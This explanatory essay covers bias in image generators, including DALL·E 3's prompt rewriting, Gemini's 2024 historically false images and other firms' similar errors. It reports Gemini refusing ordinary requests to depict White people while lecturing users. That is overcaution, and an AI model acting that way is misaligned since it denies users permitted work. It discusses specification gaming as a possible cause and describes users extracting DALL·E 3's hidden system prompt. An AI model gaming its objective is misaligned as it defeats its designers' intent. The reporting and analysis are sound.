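Bloomberg's 2023 analysis brought similar findings to a wider audience. According to *Stable Biases*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's community site, the reporters used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 faces for each of 14 jobs. Seven were stereotypically high-paying, such as lawyer and engineer, and seven were stereotypically low-paying, such as janitor and fast-food worker. Women were underrepresented in the prestigious jobs, and people with darker skin were overrepresented among low-paid workers and criminals.

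Skin tone is easier to see than race, but it is an unreliable guide to ethnicity because it varies within every ethnic group, and dim light can darken anyone's face in a picture. The sex of an invented person is also hard to judge, since the viewer has to rely on cues like hair and clothing. For images of criminals, it is also hard to choose a fair standard of comparison, because arrest and prison statistics reflect the decisions of police and courts as well as who commits crimes.

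### Did the model make the skew worse?

Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), an interview with Bloomberg's reporters, introduced their work as evidence that AI amplifies bias. The DeepLearning.AI summary specified that Stable Diffusion may amplify biases "in its training data". But a count of generated pictures can't establish this without a count of the training pictures. If only 10 per cent of the engineers a model depicts are women, the model may have exaggerated a milder skew in its training data or reproduced the same proportion.

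Comparisons with the real workforce don't settle this either. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) tested Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, and found stronger biases against women and African Americans than those in labour statistics or Google's image results. Google's results are closer to what a generator learns from, since both come from the web, but they are not the training data.

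*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) directly compared Stable Diffusion's training images with the pictures it generates. The researchers searched the training captions for 62 occupations and sampled 500 images for each. They then generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A portrait photo of an engineer". They used a face detector to select pictures with a single face and CLIP to classify the person as a man or a woman, discarding pictures where CLIP was less than 90 per cent confident.

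If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and $G$ is the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Amplification is how much further the generated images are from an even split than the training images are. Women made up 25 per cent of the training images of engineers and 10 per cent of the generated ones. Those shares are 25 and 40 percentage points from an even split, so the amplification was 15 points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like strong evidence that the model makes stereotypes worse.

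Seshadri and colleagues argued that most of this came from an unfair comparison. The test prompts never mentioned a person's sex, but 59.5 per cent of the training captions did, and caption writers mentioned it more often when it was unusual for the job. For example, 68 per cent of the captions for female mechanics specified their sex, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, of whom 200 are women. With those rates, 64 of the women and 560 of the men have captions that don't mention their sex. Women are 20 per cent of the mechanics but only about 10 per cent of the people whose captions just say "mechanic". A model that learns this accurately will draw about 10 per cent women when a user asks for "a mechanic". The drop from 20 to 10 per cent, which can look like the model exaggerating a stereotype, comes from how people write captions.

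The researchers repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts. When they excluded captions that mentioned sex, the average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 8.66. When they instead chose the captions worded most like the prompts, it fell to 6.76. This second correction also dealt with words with several meanings. For instance, many training captions with "president" referred to presidents of companies or clubs, while the model generated images of heads of state. With both corrections, the amplification fell to 4.35 points, about a third of the original figure.

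Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions themselves as prompts. Amplification then almost vanished, at 0.68 points overall and 2.05 points for captions that didn't mention sex, though both figures were still statistically distinguishable from zero. They called this a lower bound on amplification because real users don't write prompts that copy training captions.

The 4.35 points that remained for ordinary prompts varied widely with the prompt's wording. Only 1.11 points remained for "A photo of the face of" an occupation, which could be chance, but 8.72 remained for "A portrait photo of". Attorneys were mostly men in "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women in "a photo of an attorney at work". An audit that uses a single prompt can therefore misrepresent a model.

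Guidance may account for some of the remainder. It has little to exaggerate when a long caption already indicates the person's sex by mentioning a beard or a dress, but a short prompt leaves more room. The experiments varied only captions and prompts, so they can't test this. Another possible source is CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts and whose training data OpenAI has not released. The experiments also used CLIP to classify the people in the pictures by sex, so any errors it made could affect the results.

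Whether the model amplified bias thus depends on which training pictures are counted. The corrected figure is a better measure of whether the model distorted what it learned, because it compares like with like. The uncorrected figure still matters to a developer who checks a dataset by counting the people in it. If a quarter of the engineers in a dataset are women, a generator trained on it can still draw women as only one in ten engineers, and adding more pictures of women might help little if all their captions say "female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggested rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

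The correction also does not change what the user sees, which is still nine male engineers out of ten. It does not affect the comparisons with labour statistics either, because those measure how well the pictures match the world, regardless of whether the model or the data caused the mismatch.

### DALL·E 3 and the added details

The experiment with copied captions also helps explain why prompt rewriting works. When a caption specified a person's sex, the generated picture showed the same sex as the training picture 98.41 per cent of the time. A company can therefore make its image generator show more women as engineers by adding the word "woman" to some of the prompts.

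OpenAI used this approach on a larger scale in DALL·E 3. DALL·E 2 had added a few hidden words to the user's prompt, but in ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote the whole prompt. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to add detail to vague requests, mainly to make the pictures more compelling. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) asked for "A super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1". GPT-4 turned this into four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, and added yachts in the harbour. It could add people's ethnicity and sex to a prompt in the same way.

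OpenAI decided what to specify after a trial with a small number of early users, in which the images mostly showed people who were White, young and female. The majority of women is consistent with the audits, since a generator can draw men as chief executives and still draw more women overall. The early users' requests also affected the count, since people who ask for young women will get them. OpenAI described the same skew as the model's default, but the trial figures alone don't show how much of it came from the model and how much from the requests.

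OpenAI adopted the looser data filter partly to reduce the model's bias against generating women, but the change may also have made suggestive pictures more likely. Early versions of the model sometimes produced them in response to innocent prompts, such as one about a picnic, most noticeably when the pictures showed women. OpenAI didn't say whether the looser filter contributed. It added a step that redraws a picture if its classifier flags it as too racy, while steering away from whatever triggered the classifier. In the launch version, 0.7 per cent of a set of prompts designed to provoke the problem still produced such pictures.

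Adding details also caused new errors, which OpenAI called over-grounding. In one example, GPT-4 followed its rule to vary people even though the prompt was about a kingdom of tiny potato kings. It added "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" and a young White woman with freckles among the potato citizens. Early versions also gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

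Other errors arose when an added word affected more of the picture than intended. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the park changed as well as the man. In a prompt about a female violinist and a male guitarist, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, but calling him African did not have the same effect. Specifying one person's ethnicity can therefore make the rest of a picture less varied, or tie an ethnicity to a stereotyped setting.

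Some stereotypes may persist even with more detailed prompts. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion mostly drew dark-skinned people even for "a white poor person". DALL·E handled occupations better, but when asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it drew her listening to someone else. DALL·E 3 may make fewer such mistakes because it follows prompts more closely than DALL·E 2 did, but an instruction to vary people's ethnicity and sex doesn't specify their roles, such as who leads a meeting.

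### The version OpenAI chose to launch

OpenAI tested six ways of rewriting prompts. It tried two system prompts, the original and one tuned for diversity, each with no second revision, a second revision by GPT-4, or a second revision by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an older and smaller language model.

| Second revision | Score with untuned system prompt | Score with tuned system prompt |
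| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (launched) |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By specially trained GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the system prompt raised the score by only 3.2 points. Having a second model revise the untuned prompt's output raised it by 10.3 or 10.8 points, and the best combination raised it by 16.3. OpenAI launched the version with the second-lowest score of the six.

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's idea of good behaviour, and OpenAI says they are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64.0 therefore doesn't mean that 64 per cent of the pictures were acceptable, and 77.1 may still be poor. OpenAI's description of its bias tests suggests that the scores measure the rewritten prompts rather than the pictures. The tests checked whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and how it distributed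 the groups it added.

OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for each task, so readers can't tell whether the best version was better at adding variety, better at leaving prompts about potatoes alone, or both. It also gave no margin of error, so the half-point difference between the two untuned versions that had a second revision may be chance.

OpenAI gave latency, performance and user experience as the reasons for its choice. Latency is the easiest to understand, because a second language model has to finish its work before the image model can start. However, OpenAI didn't report how much time a second revision would have added or how users reacted to it. The table shows that OpenAI had versions that were better by its own measure of bias and launched without them, but not whether the gain in speed justified that decision.

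### The instructions users extracted

Soon after the launch, users got ChatGPT to reveal what appeared to be its instructions for DALL·E 3. The Decoder published the full text in *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*, noting that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. The text instructed GPT-4 to "include DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person" and specified that "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or race".

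The text was probably genuine. The Decoder got the same words from different accounts, which would be unlikely if the model were making them up. Willison extracted the text himself and argued that language models are very good at repeating text they have just been given. The text also matches the product's behavior. For example, its instructions required each prompt to begin with the type of image, and the four pelican prompts did. The system card independently confirms that OpenAI tuned the system prompt to specify more diverse people, although it does not confirm the exact wording.

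The instructions gave some protection against overcorrection by telling GPT-4 to keep to the intent of the user's prompt, ground its choices in reality, and leave the origins of fictional characters unchanged. They had no explicit exception for historical scenes, so GPT-4 would have had to infer from the general rules that a request for medieval English monks did not call for women.

The rewriting was also less hidden than in DALL·E 2. The extracted text included an instruction for GPT-4 not to list its prompts in the conversation, but Willison found that users could read them by clicking on the pictures. A user who got an unexpected result could therefore see which words GPT-4 had added.

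The wording changed over time. In December 2023 Derek Leben extracted a version that told GPT-4 to use all descents "with EQUAL probability", as he and Vincent Conitzer describe in an essay for Oxford's AI ethics institute. If OpenAI did write this, it had moved far from the target it said it used for DALL·E 2, which was the world's population. The instruction was also careless, because its six examples of descents included both "Caucasian" and "White" but none that was East Asian. A model that chose equally among the six would pick White people a third of the time.

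Conitzer and Leben used American doctors to show how much the choice of target matters. Giving five racial groups equal probability would make 20 per cent of the pictured doctors Black, matching the US population would make it about 14 per cent, and matching the profession would make it about 6 per cent. With no intervention, the share might be even lower. They thought matching either the population or the profession had a stronger case than equal probability, though they allowed that equal probability could be defended as compensation for past unfairness.

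In January 2024 Conitzer found that the diversity rule had disappeared from the extracted instructions, with obvious effects on pictures of scientists and basketball players. He and Leben didn't know why OpenAI had removed it.

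## February 2024: Gemini's historically false images and the dispute over their cause

In early February 2024 Google gave its chatbot, Gemini, the ability to generate pictures of people. Within three weeks users had found that it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms, female popes, and non-White Founding Fathers of the United States. Google called the pictures embarrassing and wrong, and switched the feature off. People still dispute how Google came to release a product that made them, and Google has published too little about the system to settle the matter.

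### From launch to pause

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) and said the new feature used the image model Imagen 2. Some later papers name Imagen 3 instead. Raghavan's account is more reliable because he was describing his own company's product at the time. The papers may have confused the model that failed with the one Google used when it restored images of people.

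Complaints spread on X from about 20 February. Reason traces them to the popular account @EndWokeness, which posted Gemini's pictures for "America's Founding Fathers", "Vikings" and "the Pope", none of which showed a White face. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) dates the first complaints to 21 February, but *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reproduces one from 20 February.

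On Wednesday, Google admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" in a statement on X, quoted in AllSides' *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024). Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that Google also said generating a wide range of people was generally a good thing because people around the world use Gemini. On Thursday the company paused the generation of all pictures of people, and on Friday it published Raghavan's explanation.

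The next week Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost $80 billion in market value, at least temporarily, according to Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024). In early March Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told an audience in San Francisco that "we definitely messed up on the image generation" and blamed poor testing. Google began to restore pictures of people in late August 2024 with Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers.

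### Wrong variety and wrong refusals

Raghavan described two separate faults, one of which was overcorrection. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see a single ethnicity every time. He wrote that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". As a result, pictures of historical scenes lacked demographic factuality, meaning that the people depicted did not match those who took part in the event. The Dispatch mentions pictures of a nineteenth-century German family of mostly non-White people and of Native American royalty in medieval Britain.

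The other fault was over-refusal. Raghavan wrote that Gemini had become "way more cautious than we intended" and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. UnHerd reports that when users asked for a White person, Gemini replied with a lecture about representation and harmful stereotypes, although it readily drew people from any other group. The Dispatch reports that it also refused to make a picture in the style of the American illustrator Norman Rockwell, on the grounds that his work idealised America.

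Each fault made the other worse. A user who asks for a medieval English knight and gets an Asian woman can normally fix the picture by asking for a White man, but Gemini could refuse that more specific request. Raghavan said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

The two faults probably arose in different components. Prompt rewriting can turn "a knight" into "an Asian woman in armour", which explains why White people were missing from pictures when users had not specified race. Platformer blamed the refusals on rewriting, but rewriting alone does not produce a lecture. The lectures more likely came from the chat model's training or from instructions about which requests to decline.

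Google's explanation of the refusals is also less complete than the rest of its account. Raghavan wrote that the model became more cautious "over time", but a finished model changes only when someone changes it. He may have meant rounds of tuning before the launch or updates after it, but he didn't say what staff had altered. A model that was only too cautious about race should also have refused many requests for Black or Asian people. Users reported that Gemini fulfilled those requests. Raghavan said Google hadn't wanted this difference, but he didn't explain it.

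### How a bad rule can pass its tests

The historical errors are easier to explain, and a hypothetical example shows how a team testing in good faith could have missed them.

Suppose a developer adopts a rule that if a prompt describes a person without giving an ethnicity, the system adds one of five groups at random, including White. The rule works well for "a nurse", since a hundred pictures show about 20 nurses from each group. But if the prompt is "a German soldier in 1943", about 80 of the 100 soldiers are not White.

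If each request returns four pictures, the chance that at least one of the soldiers is not White is

$$1 - 0.2^4 = 0.9984$$

so almost everyone who tries the prompt sees the error the first time.

Suppose the developer tests the rule on 200 occupations, with 20 pictures of each, and passes a prompt if no group makes up more than half of its pictures. Nearly every prompt passes. The 4,000 pictures include nurses, judges and plumbers but no soldier in a particular army and year, so testing another thousand occupations wouldn't reveal the problem.

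The test could even lead the developer to pick the worse of two rules. A colleague proposes adding an ethnicity only when the time and place in the prompt don't already imply one. This rule gets 90 per cent of historical prompts right, but it mistakes one occupation in twenty, such as "a blacksmith", for a historical request and adds no ethnicity. It therefore passes at most about 95 per cent of the occupations, while the cruder rule passes nearly all of them, so a team that looks only at occupations will choose the cruder rule.

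Google didn't say what it had tested before the launch, so it may have made some other mistake. But the audits of 2023 usually tested occupations, because the researchers were looking for stereotypes. Google's staff had reason to look for them too. Early prototypes of Gemini's image generator had produced racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarises an investigation by WIRED.

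### The instruction that circulated

People who blamed a rule of this kind could cite what looked like its text. According to The Dispatch, the product silently added a request to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so". The "I" is the user, who had written none of this. The text also included instructions to represent all groups equally and not to reveal the guidelines. The Dispatch objected that Google was putting words in users' mouths.

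The evidence for this wording is weaker than for the DALL·E 3 instructions of 2023, which OpenAI's system card partly confirmed. The Dispatch printed the Gemini text without explaining how anyone had obtained it, and wrote only that the system "seems to" insert such instructions. Language models can also make up instructions when users press them to reveal hidden ones. Raghavan's post mentions tuning but does not mention an instruction or rewriting.

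There is much better support for the claim that Gemini rewrote prompts in some way. Platformer reported it as fact and advertised an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose topics included why Gemini rewrites prompts to show more diversity.

The wording also fits some of the pictures. It makes no exception for history, so it would produce Asian soldiers in the Wehrmacht. But it specifies equal representation, and many of the posted sets had no White people in them. Chance could account for some of these. With five equally likely groups, a set of four pictures has no White person in it 41 per cent of the time ($0.8^4$), and angry users would post those sets. However, the instruction applies only when the user "forgot" to specify an ethnicity, so it can't explain why Gemini refused people who had specified one.

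Mike Solana, the editor of Pirate Wires, gave a more detailed account in *Google's Culture of Fear*, for which he interviewed unnamed Google employees. According to the article, when Gemini detected a request for a picture, it passed the request to a smaller language model that only rewrote prompts. Google had trained that model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. Another language model had written the training examples, following a diversity "preamble" several pages long. In Solana's example, "show me an auto mechanic" became a list that included an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The image model then drew the rewritten prompts, with safety checks before and after.

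If this is right, Raghavan's word "tuning" may be literal, and the short text in The Dispatch could be an extract from the preamble, an instruction to a different component, or an invention. The design could also have produced the error without anyone writing an instruction that called for it. Even if the preamble included an instruction to respect history, the small model would have learned to do so only if enough of its training examples showed a historical prompt left unchanged. If nearly all of them were prompts about people such as mechanics and teachers, it would have learned to vary the people in every prompt. No one at Google has publicly confirmed Solana's description, and he was openly hostile to the company's diversity policies, but the technical details are specific enough that a well-informed employee could easily have contradicted them.

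### "Behaving exactly as instructed"

Critics of Google disputed that the pictures were an accident. In posts reprinted by Stratechery, the statistician and political writer Nate Silver argued that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". He called requests for Vikings or professional ice hockey players "the base case, not an edge case", so the results were predictable and the question was why anyone had approved the release.

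Silver is right that the failure was predictable, as the arithmetic of the four soldiers suggests. OpenAI had also published a warning four months earlier, when its DALL·E 3 system card included the case of the Filipino man among the potato kings. Anyone at Google who read that card could have guessed that a similar rule might produce historically false images of Vikings.

"As instructed" could mean that Google told Gemini to vary the people in its images, or that Google wanted historically false pictures. Google certainly gave the instruction to vary people, and Raghavan defended that decision, but nobody has produced evidence that anyone at Google wanted false pictures of history. The pause came within about two days of the complaints, but its speed doesn't tell us much, because Google would have had reason to act quickly whether it had never wanted the pictures or had been content with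 them until the publicity turned bad. Documents from before the launch would be better evidence, but Google has not published any.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, changed his explanation within a week. At first he accused Google of timidity, of being so afraid of being called biased that it preferred to falsify the past. Then users examined Gemini's written answers and found, for example, that it would not say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality rules had done more harm. Thompson did not think such opinions were timid. He now blamed a culture in which Google's employees felt obliged to tell users what to think, and he called for the company to remove the people responsible, including Pichai if necessary.

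Thompson's second diagnosis is based on Gemini's written output. Different components, and perhaps different teams, produced the images, so a political slant in Gemini's essays is only indirect evidence about the cause of its Viking images. His first diagnosis explains the images quite well. Staff who feared a headline about a generator that draws only White doctors would work hard to prevent it and might give little thought to errors in the other direction.

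Several former employees supported the cultural explanation in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024). The best known, Shaun Maguire, was a partner at Google's investment arm from 2016 to 2019. He described pressure to hire and promote by race and sex, and said Gemini's pictures were a symptom of it. The investment arm called his claims baseless. David Kiferbaum, a business manager at Google until 2023, also described pressure over recruitment.

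Neither man's account concerns how Gemini handled prompts, and Maguire had left more than four years before the launch. Two other claims in the article are more directly relevant to the product. Former employees said engineers had to state the "DEI impact" (the effect on diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. If so, Google had a routine for catching one sort of error, and it would be useful to know whether it had a similar one for factual accuracy. An unnamed researcher who had worked at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, said that a model is "just a series of decisions that humans have made". That is true of every model, and developers can make some of those decisions by mistake.

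Solana's sources also complicate the cultural explanation. They complained at length about diversity policies, and one said his colleagues spent perhaps half their engineering hours making pictures diverse. But Solana concluded that the politics were a symptom and that the larger problem was that nobody was in charge. Thousands of people worked on separate pieces, rarely with one another, and nobody he spoke to could name a person responsible for the failure. A culture that pushed its politics into products would call for replacing people, as Thompson proposed, but a lack of control over the product would call for giving someone the authority to stop a launch.

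Some observers focused on the critics instead. In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, Thao Phan, co-author of the earlier critique of DALL·E 2's hidden words, connected the outcry to a longer dispute over diversity at Google, going back to the 2017 memo in which the engineer James Damore accused the company of reverse discrimination. That dispute may well explain why Gemini's pictures became a national controversy in the United States, but it can't explain why Gemini generated them.

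### Testing, and knowing what to test

Brin thought the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing". On its own, this explains why the error reached users but not why Gemini made it. It is also a little odd, because thorough testing was hardly necessary to find a rule that applied to everybody when a single request for Vikings would have exposed it. Either nobody tried a historical prompt, or somebody did and the result changed nothing.

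Brin's remark suggests that nobody tried, but Solana's sources say the Gemini team was warned about "overdiversification" before the launch, and that other teams' attempts to help were lost or ignored. Brin spoke on the record but informally, and said he had only "kind of" come out of retirement. Solana's sources were closer to the work but anonymous. If they are right, more testing alone would not have helped, because Google already knew about the problem and had nobody who would act on it.

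Brin also said that Gemini should by then be "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". He did not say how many cases there were or what baseline he was using. If Google had built the tests from prompts that users had already complained about, staff could have reached 80 per cent by fixing the responses to those prompts without changing the underlying rule. Since Gemini's pictures of people were still switched off, users could check the claim only on its other answers.

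Dave Willner, who had recently been OpenAI's head of trust and safety, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff "probably" hadn't had the time or resources to do it properly before the launch. He was guessing from his experience at OpenAI. Google had a reason to hurry because it was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her, placed the failure earlier in the development process. She argued in Time that developers need to list a product's foreseeable uses, including harmful ones, before they decide how it should behave. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor may welcome variety, but someone who asks for a medieval king probably wants historical accuracy. Gemini's developers, she wrote, had taken a "one size fits all" approach. She thought they had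 largely handled the next step well by considering which groups an error would hurt most, and so had guarded against pictures that showed only White people.

Mitchell also suggested that Google's preparation was lopsided because a generator biased towards White people was an easily foreseeable embarrassment, especially for a company whose photo software had once labelled Black people as gorillas. The need to tell different uses apart had received less publicity. Thompson's first diagnosis was similar, in that he too described a company that prepared for the criticism it expected. The two would disagree about almost everything else in the affair, as he thought Google was too concerned about diversity and she thought it had too little expertise.

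Mitchell's explanation goes further than Brin's, because a test set contains only the cases that someone thought to include. If no one had listed historical scenes as a use, testers could have spent months on nurses and plumbers without finding the problem. Her explanation of why nobody listed them is less secure, since she said she was guessing that the people best at foreseeing uses had too little power. She also no longer worked at Google and had a personal grievance against it. Solana's report of ignored warnings fits her guess better than it fits Brin's remark, even though he shares little of her politics.

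### The letter of the objective

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* sets the politics aside and treats the incident as specification gaming. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this term for behaviour that meets an objective as written but not as its designers intended. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for removing visible dirt might push the dirt under a rug. By this account, Google wanted images of diverse people and specified that in some form, but the result included Indian Vikings, which nobody had intended.

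The description fits in this broad sense, but then it hardly differs from Google's own. Raghavan also said that the tuning did what it was meant to do and failed in cases its designers had left out. In the narrower sense, specification gaming occurs when a system trained to raise a score finds a way to do so that no one intended. Something like this could have happened to Gemini. Suppose the untuned model drew 90 per cent White people, and a reward model learned to prefer pictures with fewer of them. Tuning towards that score would continue past an even mix until the model drew no White people, and the model might then also avoid fulfilling requests for a White person.

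This would explain the missing White faces, and perhaps the refusals, better than an instruction to represent all groups equally would. But nobody outside Google knows what the company rewarded. The rewriting model that Solana describes learned by copying examples, which would produce this effect only if the examples left White people out.

The essay also claims that developers can't test every prompt users will invent and that attempts to steer models fail "at the edges" when people look hard enough. The first claim is true and the second may be true in general, but Silver's objection applies here because Vikings and popes are ordinary things to ask for.

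### The same errors at Meta and Adobe

Other companies' generators made the same kinds of pictures, which is a further difficulty for explanations that depend on Google's particular culture. On 1 March 2024 Axios reported its tests of Imagine, Meta's image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages. A request for a group of popes produced Black popes, and many pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women.

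The last two results are not really diverse, since everyone in them belongs to one group. They look as if the system picked one sex, and sometimes one ethnicity, for the whole prompt instead of for each person. OpenAI had seen one person's ethnicity spread to another in DALL·E 3. Meta didn't immediately comment to Axios, so the mechanism is unknown.

Imagine also blocked prompts containing certain words, including "Nazi", "slave" and "pope", though it accepted a prompt for a group of popes. Blocking these words prevented the kinds of images that had hurt Google most, but it did not make the generator more historically accurate. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) reported that Meta may have fixed the errors over the following weekend.

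Adobe's case is more informative. For *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) gave Adobe's generator, Firefly, prompts like those that had embarrassed Google. It drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787, and Black Vikings. When he asked for a comic book character who was an old White man, Firefly drew one, but also drew a Black man, a Black woman and a White woman. He also found customers who had complained about the same thing in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini affair, including one who blamed "the woke religion".

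Albergotti argued that this pointed to a technical cause. Adobe had trained Firefly on stock, openly licensed and public domain images, a very different collection from Google's, and the company had never been known for employee activism. The two companies shared the technology and the wish to avoid stereotypes. He thought language models had trouble distinguishing cases where their designers wanted diversity from cases where they wanted accuracy, and that more capable models would come closer to solving the problem.

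The comparison with Adobe weakens the claim that Google's culture was necessary for the error. It doesn't show that the culture played no part at Google, because two companies can make the same mistake for different reasons. Albergotti's view that Adobe's culture is very different is also an impression. Concern about stereotypes was widespread across the industry, so a critic could reply that Adobe held a milder version of the same politics.

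Calling the cause "technical" is also generous. A language model that can answer questions about the Second World War has the information it needs to leave a request for a German soldier of 1943 unchanged. Whether it uses that information depends on whether the developer asks it to check before adding words to the prompt, which is a design decision. In its extracted 2023 instructions, OpenAI at least told GPT-4 to ground its choices in reality.

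Adobe's statement raises doubts about two of the other explanations. The company said it tested outputs extensively, including for whether they "match the reality of the world we live in", and admitted that Albergotti's pictures were "inadvertently off base". If the claim about testing is true, extensive testing didn't prevent the error. If the testers never tried historical scenes, that supports Mitchell over Brin. Adobe also said that Firefly was not meant for photorealistic pictures of historical events, though customers were bound to try making them.

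Adobe had also tried to fix bias in the data rather than steer the finished model, as The Algorithmic Bridge recommends. It trained Firefly on what it called diverse datasets and, according to Platformer, had paid photographers to take thousands of new pictures. Firefly still drew Black Vikings. Adobe didn't say in its statement whether the data, hidden words or something else produced them. More varied data would not teach a model when varying people's appearance is historically inaccurate unless the data also included well-captioned pictures of the past.

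### The opposite failure, weeks later

In April 2024 Meta's image generator failed in the opposite way. Mia Sato of The Verge tried dozens of times to generate a picture of an Asian man with a White woman, using prompts such as "Asian man and white wife", but kept getting two Asian people. According to VentureBeat, she got a mixed couple only once, a White man with an Asian woman, and the man was noticeably older. Thorbecke repeated the test for CNN in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*. Asked for an Asian woman with a White husband, the generator produced an East Asian couple. Asked for a Black woman with a White husband, it mostly produced Black couples.

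These users had stated who should be in the picture, so a rule about unspecified people should not have affected the results. The image model is the more likely cause. If most couples in its training pictures showed two people of the same ethnicity, or if the word "Asian" affected everyone in a scene, it would struggle to give two people different ethnicities. NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* reported that by 10 April the tool could produce the couple but still failed with some prompts.

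Engadget's *Meta's AI image generator struggles to create images of couples* reports that a request for "a diverse group of people" produced nine White faces and one person of colour. About a month earlier, Meta's generator had been putting Asian women in images of colonial America. Meta may have switched off whatever added variety after the report in Axios, returning the model to its defaults, or the two tests may have reached different versions of the product. Either way, it is hard to attribute both results to a single ideology at Meta.

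OpenAI's DALL·E 3 handled diversity inconsistently in the same period. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested it in March and April. For "a group of rich people", it rewrote the prompt to ask for a "diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. For "rich people", the typical rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity, and the people in the pictures were mostly alike. For "a successful person", all 20 pictures showed a young White man, although none of the rewritten prompts specified age, sex or ethnicity, so those traits came from the image model's own defaults.

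The samples are small, and OpenAI may have changed its instructions during the test. But a difference of three words should matter only to a system that reacts to phrases instead of recognizing when variety is appropriate. The developer of such a system can turn the variety up and get Asian Founding Fathers, or turn it down and get 20 White men in suits, but no setting in between gets both requests right.

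This leaves less for Google's culture to explain about the Vikings and soldiers than its critics supposed. An explanation specific to Google remains more plausible for the refusals than for Gemini's other faults, and Google disclosed the least about them. Albergotti's request for an old White man did produce one, along with three people he hadn't asked for, and the reports on Meta's generator describe blocked words and wrong people but no lectures about asking for a White person. Reporters tried only a few prompts on either product, so they could have missed refusals or lectures.

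## 2024 to 2026: Teaching generators when diversity fits the request

To handle both Vikings and doctors well, a generator has to determine whether variety fits each request. Since 2024, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method, to test how well generators do this. They have also tried to improve generators' performance, mostly by running a language model before the image model.

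### What a diversity instruction costs

After the Gemini affair, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much less accurately image generators depict the race and sex of historical groups when instructed to be diverse. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each case names a historical event and a group that took part in it. The answer key records which races or sexes were present in the group and which was dominant.

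To collect the cases, the researchers had GPT-4o list ten famous events for each combination of period, culture and majority group, and three kinds of participant for each event. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about who took part, and GPT-4o filled in the answers from those passages. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93 per cent of the answers correct.

The test prompt asked for an image showing the faces of "the representative people" in the group. A program called FairFace found the faces in each picture and assigned each one to one of seven races and one of two sexes. The two most useful scores are averages, over all pictures, of

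$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups rightly shown} + \text{groups rightly left out}}{\text{all groups}}$$

$$\text{surplus} = \frac{\text{groups shown} - \text{groups really present}}{\text{all groups}}$$

For example, the delegates to the US constitutional convention of 1787 were all White. If a picture of them has White, Black and East Asian faces, it correctly includes one of the seven groups and correctly omits four, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71 per cent. It wrongly includes two groups, so its surplus is 2/7, or 29 per cent.

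The researchers tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 with and without two diversity instructions from earlier research. One added "from diverse racial groups" to the prompt, and the other told the model to assume that anyone could belong to the group regardless of skin colour or race. The cases about sex used equivalent instructions.

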